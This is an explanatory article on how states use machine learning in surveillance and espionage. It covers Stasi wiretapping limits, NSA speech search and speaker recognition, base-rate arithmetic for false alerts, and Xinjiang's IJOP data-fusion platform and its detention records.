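# AI in State Surveillance and Espionage

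## How states watch people and gather secrets, and what machine learning changes

Surveillance is a state's systematic monitoring of people, whether named suspects or a whole population. Espionage is the secret gathering of information that another state, organisation or person wants to protect. Police forces and domestic security services do most surveillance, and foreign intelligence services do most espionage, but some methods, such as telephone taps, serve both purposes. Both have long produced more recordings, photographs and records than staff could examine. States now do much of this examination with machine learning, in which a program learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer.

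The work follows a fairly regular order. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, a public guide to the 18 American intelligence organisations, lists six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination (handing the result to the president and other decision-makers) and evaluation. Without planning and evaluation, four steps remain, and dissemination here covers anything a state does with the result.

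Collection means gathering information through wiretaps, street cameras, informers or hacking into foreign servers. Processing makes the material usable by decoding it, translating it, or transcribing and filing it. In analysis, someone works out what the material means and whom it concerns. Action is what the state does next, such as arresting someone, refusing them entry at the border, changing a policy or ordering more collection. Tape recorders and cameras made collection easy decades before any technology did the same for analysis.

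### The limit that staff set: the Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, probably had more people working for it, relative to the country's population, than any other secret police. According to *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from the German federal archives, it had about 91,000 full-time staff on 31 October 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants. The Soviet KGB had one for almost 600. The Stasi also had about twice as many informers as staff. The usual figure is 189,000, which DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) traces to research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs; the earlier estimate was 174,000. Together, staff and informers made up roughly one in 57 of the country's 16 million people.

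These totals overstate how many people carried out surveillance. Stasi staff included passport officers and the shop assistants on the housing estate where the party leadership lived. Some informers only lent a flat for secret meetings, and the Bundesarchiv warns that the number of informers is a poor guide to how deeply the Stasi reached into society.

The bottleneck can be seen more exactly in the telephone department, whose work Angela Schmole reconstructed from the files in *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren* (2006). In the 1960s its listeners wore headphones and took notes by hand, rewinding tapes repeatedly to separate useful remarks from family gossip. On one day in October 1978, a single unit tapped 14 lines between East and West Berlin and recorded 783 calls. It considered 33 items from these calls operationally significant, about one for every 24 calls. One of the items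 was a planned escape to the West.

Automatic recorders then multiplied the number of calls tapped. In the first nine months of 1989, the district office in Karl-Marx-Stadt tapped 444,000 calls and produced 10,266 transcripts, or one for every 43 calls. In Leipzig the ratio was one for every 17. Listeners may have heard other calls and found them too dull to transcribe, but the department soon wiped its tapes, so anything not written down was lost.

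Sources disagree about how much the Stasi could tap at once. The Bundesarchiv says the ministry could listen to at most 4,000 calls simultaneously in the late 1980s and had far too few staff to evaluate them. Schmole writes of nearly 20,000 taps in East Berlin alone. The Bundesarchiv may be counting calls overheard, and Schmole connections switched on. Even the lower figure would mean about four simultaneous calls for each of the department's thousand or so employees, including technicians and the night shift. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's records, by the early 1980s the department lacked the people and equipment for the orders it was receiving, and in 1983 the ministry took away its work against the West.

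The Stasi's surveillance of letters was also limited by how much people could read. Machines in Leipzig could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters in a shift. An internal Stasi thesis credited one reader with about 800 a day, but the Bundesarchiv finds it hard to believe that anyone could regularly read that many, because handwriting varied and the list of things to look for kept growing.

### Warrants, targets and bulk

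The Stasi's two departments chose their material differently. A telephone tap always began with a person or a number. The mail department could also pull out letters by the look of the envelope or the handwriting, whoever the sender was. Modern surveillance law depends heavily on that difference, and three terms carry most of it. A warrant is a formal authorisation, usually from a judge and in some countries from a minister, for a search or an interception on stated grounds. Targeted collection gathers the communications or records of people, addresses or devices that investigators have picked out beforehand. Bulk collection gathers communications or records in quantity without first choosing individual suspects. (The Stasi normally tapped telephones without any judge's order, in breach of East Germany's own constitution.)

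A warrant can authorise bulk collection too. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights described how British agencies did this under an older law. Their bulk warrants named no person or premises. An agency picked the communications links most likely to carry foreign traffic of interest and, as far as the judges could tell, intercepted everything on them. Computers then applied "selectors", search terms that might be as specific as one person's email address, and built an index of the matches. Analysts could open only indexed communications, and had to record why they needed to.

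The judges objected that a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, and that the application did not have to say what categories of selector the agency would use. They did not object to the breadth as such. The selectors determined which messages a person might read, so nobody outside the agency had checked the most important choice in advance. Rules of this kind apply mainly when an analyst opens a message. If software has already read and summarised everything collected, much of the analysis may be over by then.

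### Recording what people do, understanding what they say

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, distinguishes spying from surveillance in the best-known account of what AI changes, *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, 2023). A private detective hired to spy on a neighbour uses a bug or phone tap and reports the neighbour's conversations, while one hired for surveillance reports where the neighbour went, what they bought and whom they met.

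Computers made it cheap to record everyone's movements and purchases at once. Phones log locations, cards log purchases, and storage costs so little that the data is kept. An investigator can therefore search last year's data for something nobody was looking for at the time, such as which red cars used a certain road. This is mass surveillance, a record of what everyone does. Monitoring conversations stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen. Schneier uses "mass spying" to mean understanding what everyone says, and he argued that software that could summarise conversations and sort them by topic would make it possible. His "spying" is broader than espionage, since a police force can do it to its own citizens.

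The Stasi's figures support the first half of the argument, since it recorded more than its staff could listen to. The second half was still a forecast in 2023. Schneier based it on what commercial software could do with an hour-long meeting, and cited no government already doing the same with intercepted calls. He conceded that the tools miss some things and get others wrong, but replied that people do too, and that software can be copied by the million. His reply is stronger on cost than on error, because a faulty model repeats its fault in every file it processes, while a tired listener spoils only one.

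By 2026 the two kinds of report were becoming harder to tell apart. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier on Security, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of video tools that accept questions in ordinary language. Older systems offered a few dozen preset searches, but an officer can ask the newer ones to find two men handing a bag to each other, or a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," said an official from a European country that uses the technology in its cities. Officers can now use footage of what people do to ask what they are up to. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Schneier on Security, July 2026) compares such systems with East Germany's network of human watchers and calls the older methods archaic. It expects the main damage to come from people censoring themselves.

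### The tools, and the steps they speed up

A **classifier** puts items into categories. Its makers show it thousands of examples that people have already labelled, such as photographs marked "lorry" or "no lorry", and adjust it until its answers match the labels. It then scores each new photograph. Email filters catch spam this way. Intelligence agencies use classifiers mainly for triage, which means sorting collected material so that analysts first see what is likely to matter. Triage speeds up processing, but it helps analysis only if the ranking is good, because analysts may never see the lowest-ranked items.

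An **embedding** is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a face, a voice or a piece of text. During training, a program adjusts how it computes these lists until photographs of the same person produce lists that are closer together than those of different people. A computer can then compare faces by arithmetic, millions of times a second. Embeddings of text work similarly, so a search for "explosives" can also find a message that mentions only fertiliser and a detonator. Here again machine learning improves processing, because analysts can search a collection by similarity without anyone having to label it first.

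Recognition systems use embeddings in two ways. In one-to-one checking, a passport gate compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph and decides whether they match. In **one-to-many search**, the system compares one face or voice with every entry in a database to find out whose it is. This speeds up analysis, because identifying a stranger used to take an investigator. Schmole describes a manual forerunner, the Stasi's "voice bank" of about 2,000 recordings, mostly of opponents, which staff catalogued by features such as dialect and tone.

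One-to-many search is much more prone to mistakes, because every entry is another chance of a false match, meaning a reported match between two different people. If each comparison has probability *q* of a false match and the database holds *n* entries, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *q* when that product is small. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is only roughly true. Searching 10,000 entries with an error rate of one in a million, which would seem negligible at a passport gate, produces a false match for about one innocent person in 100.

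The system reports a similarity score rather than a certain match, so its operator has to set a **threshold**, the score above which it reports a match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the system is looking for. The threshold also determines how many alerts reach the officers who have to act on them.

**Data fusion** links records from separate sources to one person and analyses them together. A number-plate reading, a hotel registration and a phone bill reveal little separately, but together they may show who met whom, and where. Investigators long did this with card indexes, one suspect at a time, whereas software does it for everyone in the files. The main weakness is that the software can link records to the wrong person. If it treats two men with the same name and birthday as one, it attributes each man's history to the other.

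A **language model** is an AI system trained on text that can summarise, translate, classify and answer questions. It speeds up processing by translating intercepted letters, and analysis by finding which of 10,000 letters discuss a strike. Schneier's forecast relies on this tool, which comes closest to replacing the listener with headphones, though the computing also costs money. The model can also include something in a summary that nobody said, and an officer who reads only the summary cannot tell.

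An **AI agent** is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might run a search, read the result and choose what to look up next, repeating this until it finds an answer or stops without one. Agents can speed up collection, analysis or action, depending on the task. An agent does collection when it probes a foreign network for a way in, analysis when it works through a suspect's bank records, and action if an agency lets it freeze the suspect's account.

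### Why most alerts can be wrong

Faster work at the first three steps sends more names to the fourth, but how many of those names are right depends on how rare the target is, which software cannot change. Suppose that one million people walk past a camera and that 100 of them are on a watchlist, the list of people a recognition system is set to find. The system detects 90% of those 100, so it raises 90 true alerts and misses ten people. Suppose also that it raises a false alert for one in every 1,000 of the others. Because there are 999,900 others, even that low rate produces about 1,000 false alerts. The officers therefore receive about 1,090 alerts, of which about 8% are right.

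| False alerts among people not on the watchlist | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Statisticians call the share of targets in the crowd the base rate. Write *p* for the base rate, *d* for the share of targets the system detects and *f* for the share of other people it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are right is then

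*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is one in 10,000, innocent people outnumber wanted people by 9,999 to one, so even a small *f* produces many false alerts. For half the alerts to be right, *f* has to fall to about one in 11,000, slightly below the base rate. Better detection hardly helps, because a system that flagged all 100 wanted people and still flagged one in 1,000 of the others would be right in 9% of its alerts instead of 8%.

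The camera's location matters as much as the quality of the software. If the camera stood where people on the watchlist gather, and 10,000 of the million passers-by were on the list, the same system with its one false alert per 1,000 would give 9,000 true alerts and 990 false ones, so about 90% of its alerts would be correct. A police force can therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim of "99.9% accuracy" until it knows who will pass the camera. Detection and false-alert rates in the street also differ from those in the laboratory, and they change with the light, the camera and the length of the watchlist.

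False alerts take up staff time as well as harming the people who are stopped. If an officer needs five minutes to check each one, the 1,090 alerts take 91 hours of work, and the staff shortage that held back the Stasi's telephone department recurs at the checking stage. Checking catches some errors, but if two people look alike enough for the software to confuse them, the officer may confuse them too. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but the software then misses more of the people on the list.

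The same arithmetic applies to a program that scans messages for signs of a plot, where the targets are likely to be even rarer. If there were ten plotters among a million people, a program as accurate as the one in the table's last row would find nine and wrongly flag ten other people.

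## The US National Security Agency and searchable speech

Like the Stasi's telephone department, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, recorded far more speech than its linguists could listen to. "There weren't enough ears," Thomas Drake, a linguist who worked there until 2008 and later became a whistleblower, told The Intercept (2015), an American news site. The agency turned to software that let analysts search recorded calls for a word, much as they would search email. Most of what outsiders know about this software comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. Many of them are articles from an internal newsletter in which staff recommended new tools to colleagues, so they are good evidence of what the agency used and where, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

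### Three generations of software

RHINEHART, the first of three systems, reached analysts as a prototype in 2004. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (Picone, 2006) described it to newsletter readers as already in use across the agency, in many languages. RHINEHART relied on commercial software from a startup, Nexidia. Analysts could give it a list of words to look for in incoming calls, or search months of past calls. Suggested terms included "detonator", "hydrogen peroxide", "Baghdad" and the name of Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. Persian-speaking analysts who searched for "negotiations" or "America" found a call in which an important Iranian target discussed the formation of Iraq's new government.

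VoiceRT, short for Voice in Real Time, was due to begin operating in Baghdad in September 2006. It labelled recordings by language, dialect and speaker, and its designers meant it to index a million recorded segments, or "cuts", a day. The Intercept (2018) reported from a second batch of documents that VoiceRT could process more than 25 foreign languages by 2010.

The third system was probably SPIRITFIRE. The NSA's *How Is Human Language Technology Progressing?* (2011) mentions a voice project of that name in connection with an agency-wide deployment in 2012. A page of the secret intelligence budget for 2013, published as The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015), describes VoiceRT's successor without naming it. The new system would offer keyword search based on speech-to-text, and "paired dialogue transcription", presumably a transcript that separates the two speakers.

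Readers can check the newsletter's enthusiastic claims against the same budget page, which shows how many voice files the agency planned to make searchable and how many it managed.

| Fiscal year | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,000,000 | 255,000 |
| 2009 | 300,000 | 263,000 |
| 2010 | 500,000 | about 254,000 |
| 2011 | 350,000 | about 285,000 |

The agency missed its target in all four years. It blamed the last miss on the retirement of VoiceRT systems outside its Washington headquarters. It is unclear from the budget page whether the counts are daily or yearly. The 2008 target equals VoiceRT's planned daily capacity, which suggests the counts are daily. If they are yearly, the system handled only a tiny part of what its designers intended.

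### How a recording becomes searchable

A program first cuts the sound into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, because a speech sound barely changes in so short a time. It then calculates how much energy each frame has at different pitches. An acoustic model, trained on recordings that people transcribed by hand, estimates which phoneme the frame belongs to. Phonemes are the smallest units of speech that distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds of "bat" and "cat".

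Some systems index phonemes. When an analyst types "Musharraf", the software converts the name into phonemes and searches for matching sounds. AFCEA, a US association for military communications, described a commercial product of this kind, Fast-Talk, that could find a name however people spelled it and search hundreds of hours of telephone messages in seconds. The name does not have to be in any dictionary. Short search terms, however, also match parts of longer words by chance.

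Speech-to-text systems also assemble the phonemes into words, using a pronouncing dictionary and statistics about which words tend to follow others. The index then lists, for each word, the recordings in which it occurs and the second at which someone says it. A query searches only the index, so the system doesn't have to process the audio again. VoiceRT was running phonetic searches in 2007, and its successor was meant to search text.

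### Why a rough transcript is enough

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate. It counts the words that the software replaced with wrong ones (*S*), left out (*D*) or inserted (*I*), and divides the total by the number of words the speaker actually said (*N*):

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose a caller says "bring the detonator to the house on Thursday" and the software writes "ring the detonator to a house Thursday evening". It has replaced two words ("bring" and the second "the"), dropped "on" and added "evening". Four errors for eight spoken words make a word error rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. An analyst who searches for "detonator" still finds the call.

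*SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), a secret British paper, compared three commercial speech-to-text systems on intercepted conversations, mostly in Northern Irish accents. The best system, from the American firm BBN, whose software the NSA also used, had a word error rate of 63%, which further tuning reduced to 60%. The worst had a rate of 101%. Apart from words it always got right, most of which occurred only once, the BBN system was most accurate on "craic", Irish slang for fun, at 94%.

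GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had used the BBN system since about 2004 and considered its unaided transcripts worthless. GCHQ nevertheless used a version with an error rate above 100% to detect, "with high reliability", telephone numbers that Caribbean drug runners read out to each other. Its engineers had adjusted the word statistics to favour strings of digits, so the software recognised digits well despite doing badly on other words.

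Repetition also makes a word easier to find. If the software catches a word only half the time and the callers say it three times, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, assuming the errors are independent. They may not be, since a strong accent can make the software miss the word all three times. A rough transcript is also a poor basis for action, because losing one "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Someone still has to listen to the calls that a search returns, and the calls it misses go unheard. The analyst also has to guess what people will say aloud, and GCHQ had trouble persuading its analysts to propose search terms at all.

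### Searches in Mexico City, New York and Afghanistan

The most detailed account of a search comes from Mexico City, where a joint NSA and CIA unit had been testing the tools since May 2010. According to the NSA's *SIGINTers Use Human Language Technology to Great Advantage* (2010), the city's emergency line received a bomb threat that August against a car belonging to a US embassy official. Police found no bomb. The unit searched more than 1,300 conversations from two days for the word "bomba" and got 40 results. The third was a call by a Mexican security official investigating the threat. Finding it took less than four minutes, a task that might previously have taken the site's linguists most of a day.

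The search let the linguists skip about 97% of the calls. Some of the other 39 results may have been about pumps, since "bomba" also means "pump". However, the search led the linguists to a friendly government's investigator, and the article does not claim that it identified whoever made the threat. The unit wrote 33 reports from voice interception between May and July 2010, all using the software, compared with about 20 in all of 2009. This is fair evidence of higher output, but the article gives no estimate of how many important calls the software missed.

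In September 2007 the NSA targeted Iran's delegation to the United Nations in New York, after obtaining legal authorisation for surveillance on American soil. The agency's *Tips for a Successful Quick Reaction Capability* (2007) lists 143 delegates and about 2,000 voice cuts, or recordings, a day. Software removed recordings with little or no speech, searched for passages where people gave out email addresses, and picked out the foreign minister's voice. Five or six analysts at a time still worked through the recordings, from four in the morning until eleven at night. They used colour codes to mark recordings as new, waiting or done, and a spreadsheet to look up each delegate's position, passport number and date of birth.

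The tools performed worse in languages with less training material. In the NSA's *Finding Nuggets — Quickly — in a Heap of Voice Collection* (2011), an official from the agency's Texas site credited the Spanish tools with helping to find tunnels in Tijuana, but expected the Afghan systems to need many more months to perform as well. The new models for Pashto and Farsi had few transcribed recordings to learn from, and some of the intercepted radio traffic was very noisy. The NSA's *Human Language Technology Research* (2015), a section of the same secret budget, requested $29.4 million for 2013. One aim was for new speech-to-text models to need a quarter less hand-labelled data.

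### Recognising a voice

Speaker recognition identifies who is talking, regardless of the words or language. Modern systems use one-to-many search with embeddings that reflect the shape of the speaker's throat and mouth and their habits of speech. The NSA's tools of the 2000s followed much the same procedure with an older mathematical model of each speaker's vocal tract. In a military project described in the NSA's *Voice Biometrics Capability Proven During Recent Technology Demonstration* (2008), staff recorded a person of interest, stored a model of the voice with the person's other biometric data, and compared later recordings with it.

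Cusmariu (2006), in *Technology that Identifies People by the Sound of Their Voices*, reported that software from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had confirmed the voices of Osama bin Laden, his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri and Saddam Hussein in recordings. The software could also rule people out. When the FBI asked whether a man it was interrogating in Iraq was a terrorist called Abu Hakim, the software found no match, and a native-speaking linguist agreed. The FBI later arrested the man on other evidence. As a test, analysts compared old recordings of Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee who had telephoned the Soviet embassy in 1980 and whom the FBI took five years to identify. The recordings matched, and the NSA was already using the method to search for spies among its own staff.

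Other articles from the same year show how much identification depended on the quality of the recording. The Intercept's *328 NSA Documents Reveal “Vast Network” of Iranian Agents* (2018) recounts that two of five al-Zawahiri messages produced no confident match until MIT supplied new software. A bin Laden recording from 2003 was too poor to identify until another company's program enhanced it. The agency then reported a "perfect match". A match is weaker evidence when analysts expect a certain voice and process the sound until it fits than when they get the match at the first attempt.

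Some targets disguised their voices electronically, and one recording sounded like a cartoon chipmunk. By 2010 the NSA had software to detect such alterations, which found at least 80 examples in more than a million pieces of audio from Yemen. GCHQ set up a system for a network of Afghan drug traffickers, then ran it on the communications traffic of a whole postal district to find more targets. Searches on that scale can produce false matches even when the error rate is low. Comparing 10,000 calls with 100 stored voices takes a million comparisons, so an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce about ten false matches.

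### From hand-built models to very large neural networks

The recognisers of the 2000s were mostly hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of short states and store statistics about the sounds to expect in each. They did best on the kind of speech their makers had trained them on. Cambridge University's speech group, CUED, had the lowest word error rate in a 1997 test on broadcast news, at 16%. The British working group estimated that transcribing intercepts for training cost about £1,500 per hour of speech, or roughly half a million pounds for 300 to 400 hours. *Babel Overview* (2011), from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funding body, noted that 330 languages had more than a million speakers but that researchers had studied only a few. Building a system for a new language took months or years.

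Neural networks began to replace parts of these systems around 2010, and later models used a single network to turn sound into text. Such a network can learn from transcripts of uneven quality if it has enough of them. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of internet audio in nearly 100 languages, about 2,000 times as much as Britain's half a million pounds would have bought. Training on one language also helps the model with related ones.

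Transcribing clean speech is now nearly a solved problem. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, released in 2025, has a word error rate of about 1.6% on a standard test of people reading audiobooks in English. Telephone conversation is harder because people interrupt each other, mumble and leave sentences unfinished. OpenAI measured word error rates for Whisper of about 14% on recorded calls between strangers and 18% on calls between friends and relatives, and newer systems have probably improved on both. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including less-resourced ones, and gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them. Its word error rates are higher because one wrong character makes the whole word count as an error.

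The British group had expected accuracy on intercepts to stall at around 80%. Whisper passed that level on public telephone recordings, but the people recorded were not hiding anything, and intercepted calls may be noisier. An agency that could find a telephone number in transcripts with an error rate above 100% can do much more with transcripts that have an error rate of 18%, including having a language model summarise them.

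### What the agency has acknowledged

The documents show that the NSA was searching speech by keyword from 2004 and identifying speakers by software at about the same time. No leaked document shows which models it runs now or how much of its collection they process. The agency has funded the government's regular tests of speaker recognition since 1996, according to *Speaker Recognition* (2006), a US government guide, and its current tools are probably at least as good as those companies sell.

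Less is known about Americans' calls. The Intercept (2015) answered "maybe" to the question of whether the NSA transcribes them. It found no document showing whether the agency applied speech recognition to calls collected under Section 702, the law under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This collection also records Americans who talk to those foreigners. At that time, every known example of speech-to-text seemed to involve interception abroad. The New York operation, which became public in 2018, used keyword search on American soil, though against foreign officials and with legal authorisation.

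Officials have said little about the NSA's speech technology. In 2015 an NSA spokesperson did not answer detailed questions about speech recognition, writing instead that the agency "employs a variety of technologies" and applies rigorous privacy protections. The Intercept (2015) reported that Robert Litt, then the intelligence agencies' chief lawyer, told a public forum, "I am not acknowledging that these techniques exist even." Yet the NSA's classification guide listed the existence of its speech-to-text models as unclassified. In 2018 the agency would neither confirm nor deny the speaker-recognition documents.

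Litt argued that if the agency has the legal authority to collect a call, it makes no difference whether software or "800 monkeys sitting at typewriters" then transcribe it. But the published court orders appear to contain nothing specific about processing, and a rule written when people did the listening permits far more once software can transcribe every call. Voice models raise a similar problem. Andrew Clement, a computer scientist who studies surveillance, believes the agency would class them as metadata, meaning information about a call, which US law protects less than the call's content. Timothy Edgar, a former privacy official for the intelligence agencies, said he would be surprised by that reading, because software must collect and analyse what a person says before it can extract the voice.

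## Xinjiang's policing platform and the merging of personal records

Police in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, have tried to combine almost every kind of record about a person. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) takes in data from checkpoints, cameras, petrol stations and home visits, links it to individuals, and sends officials the names of people to investigate. It is probably the best-documented case of data fusion in policing.

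Xinjiang has about 26 million inhabitants. Around 45% are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and 42% are Han Chinese, the majority in China as a whole. In late 2016 the authorities began interning Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial in "political education" camps. They used the policing platform to identify many of the people they interned. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that up to a million people were held.

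### Who built it

Xinjiang's regional government decided to merge its records after deadly riots in the capital, Urumqi, in 2009. Three engineers who worked for the government at the time described the decision to the Associated Press. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that officials concluded the police had missed the warning signs because they could not identify the people they considered dangerous. The police had databases, but nobody had connected them. Officials therefore wanted a central database with records from banks, railways and phone companies, and complete information on every suspect and their relatives going back three generations.

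Human Rights Watch used procurement notices to trace the platform to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. One CETC subsidiary supplied the platform and another wrote the app that officials use with it. In March 2016 CETC announced that it had won a government contract for a program to predict terrorism by flagging unusual behaviour.

Kang gives the central role to Landasoft, a Shanghai company that had sold Chinese police an IBM program called i2, which analyses connections between people. Landasoft then made its own version. One of its project managers wrote in a leaked email that "the platform is developed based on i2." The two accounts are compatible if CETC delivered the whole system and Landasoft supplied its data-analysis software, but neither explains how the companies divided the work.

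### What goes into it

Most records in Xinjiang carry the person's national identity card number, or can be traced to it through a phone, a vehicle or a face, which makes them easier to link than records that share only a name and a birthday. At petrol stations, for example, equipment reads the number plate and drivers have to swipe their identity cards before filling up, a rule that came into force at some stations in July 2016. The platform can then compare the driver with the vehicle's registered owner. If they are different people, it sends an official to ask why.

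The screens and source code of the police app show several other sources of this kind.

| Source | What it records | What can raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Identity cards, faces, codes that identify phones | Someone on a watchlist passes, or carries another person's card |
| Electricity meters | Consumption and dates | "Unusual" consumption |
| Phones | Registered owner, location, installed software | The phone goes "off-grid", or someone else is using it |
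| Travel records | Destination, reason for leaving, last known movement | A stay abroad "for too long" |
| Home visits | Family members, religion, passports, habits | More or fewer people at home than the household reported |

Residents know that checkpoints read their cards and photograph their faces, but they may not know that devices called "data doors" at some checkpoints also collect their phones' identifying codes. Police also inspect phones openly. One man told Human Rights Watch that officers stopped his car, plugged in his iPhone and gave it back five minutes later without explaining what they were looking for. The platform also seems to receive details of parcel deliveries, including X-ray images of the packages.

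Officials type in much of the remaining information. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 people from government offices and state companies to visit households regularly. The app prompts them to enter a resident's height to the centimetre, blood type, bank account and the colour of any car.

### How an alert becomes an order

Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, but they rebuilt dozens of screens and read the source code behind others. Their findings are strong evidence of what officials had to check and record, but weaker evidence of how the central system chose the names, because the researchers never saw that system running.

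The central system sends officials tasks labelled "investigative missions" in the app. An alert about a household's unusual electricity use gives the dates and the meter reading. The official investigates and picks a reason from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farm work, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The official then reports whether the police should investigate in depth. The app also records officials' locations when they submit information and scores them on the tasks they complete.

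The system's instructions at a checkpoint can take effect at once. Its source code contains three possible orders for a person it has matched: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately.

Names also reach officials through the police hierarchy. Work instructions summarised by the University of British Columbia (UBC) describe how names pass to police stations and home-visit offices, then to the smaller units where people live and work. The origin of the instructions is hard to establish because they come from a website where officials often post model documents anonymously, but a 2019 report from a county in northern Xinjiang describes similar procedures.

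The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. Some are religious, such as unofficial imams and people who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others include people who have given up their smartphones, have more children than the law allows, or seldom use the front door. Officials must also record whether someone uses any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, Telegram and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around censorship. Human Rights Watch found that most of the criteria mention neither religion nor ethnicity, and that many have no clear connection with terrorism.

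### Four phone calls and the Aksu List

In March 2017, a woman in Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang, received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), which calls her Ms. T, describes her entry in the Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees. The entry records the length of the calls to the second and the platform's reason for flagging her, "links to sensitive countries".

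Police interrogated Ms. T and asked about her sister, who lives abroad. Officials sent Ms. T to a camp. When Human Rights Watch called the foreign number, the sister answered. She had lost direct contact with her family but had heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was now working in a factory and could go home only at weekends. The sister believes Ms. T is working there against her will, because she had trained for a different career.

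The platform correctly recorded that Ms. T had received calls from a foreign number. The fault lay in the rule that treated a call from abroad as grounds for suspicion. More accurate software would only have applied that rule to more people.

The other entries list similar reasons for detention. Officials detained one man because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They detained a woman for a trip to the city of Kashgar and an overnight stay in another town, both in 2013. They detained some people for repeatedly switching off their phones, and others whom they considered untrustworthy because they were "born after the 1980s".

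Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, or just over 200. About four in five of these people were on the list because a relative had shared forbidden material or was in detention. The other 40 or so, about 2% of the whole list, had allegedly downloaded or shared such material themselves. The list contains no allegation that any of these 200 or so people committed or plotted violence.

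The spreadsheet came from an anonymous source through Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it, and two experts on Xinjiang judged it authentic. The spreadsheet covers only part of one prefecture, but a leaked list from Qaraqash county, in the south, includes comparable reasons. According to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Ideological Transformation*, officials there objected to one person who had "applied for a passport and didn't leave the country".

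### One week in June 2017

Leaked bulletins, published in 2019 by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) as part of the China Cables, show the platform working on a much larger scale. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, called them "very authentic". The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that from 19 to 25 June the platform sent the four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

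| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |

The bulletin gives no outcome for the remaining 419. Over one week, officials sent more than 2,200 people a day to the camps, 22 times as many as they detained on criminal grounds.

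These figures show only how often officials acted on an alert. They are not evidence that two thirds of the alerts were right, because no court or other independent body had examined whether the people flagged were dangerous.

The officials who checked the names also found many faulty or outdated records. Some people had moved away, some phones were registered under false details, and some identity documents belonged to dead people but were still in use. The Command, the Communist Party body running the crackdown, treated these gaps as grounds for suspicion. It called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and told the prefectures to pursue them.

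Four days later, the Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) reported a search of users of Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app also known as Zapya. The platform counted 1,869,310 Uyghur users since July 2016, roughly one Uyghur in six. It compared them with lists of fugitives, detainees, unauthorised imams, people who had stayed abroad and others, and flagged 40,557, about 2% of them. Local officials had to investigate each flagged person and report within three days. They were to put anyone they could not clear of suspicion in "concentrated training".

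The platform merged personal records to help police decide whom to examine first. Use of a popular app revealed almost nothing about a person, so the platform searched for users who also appeared in other records. This reduced the work by 98%, but it also extended suspicion from one person to another, because some of the lists covered people connected with an imam or an emigrant.

### Rules, machine learning and labour

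Machine learning does some of the identification. The police app includes software from the Chinese company Face++ that checks whether a person's face matches the photograph on a document, and some of the cameras that feed the platform can recognise faces. A former police officer told Kang that cameras often misidentified people, which he discovered when he checked their identity cards.

Choosing whom to suspect seems to have required much simpler methods. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform appeared to run on "if a, then b" rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". Other bulletins fit that description. The Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card, which a program can find by counting. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017)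 lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and applied for a Chinese visa, whom a program can find by comparing two lists.

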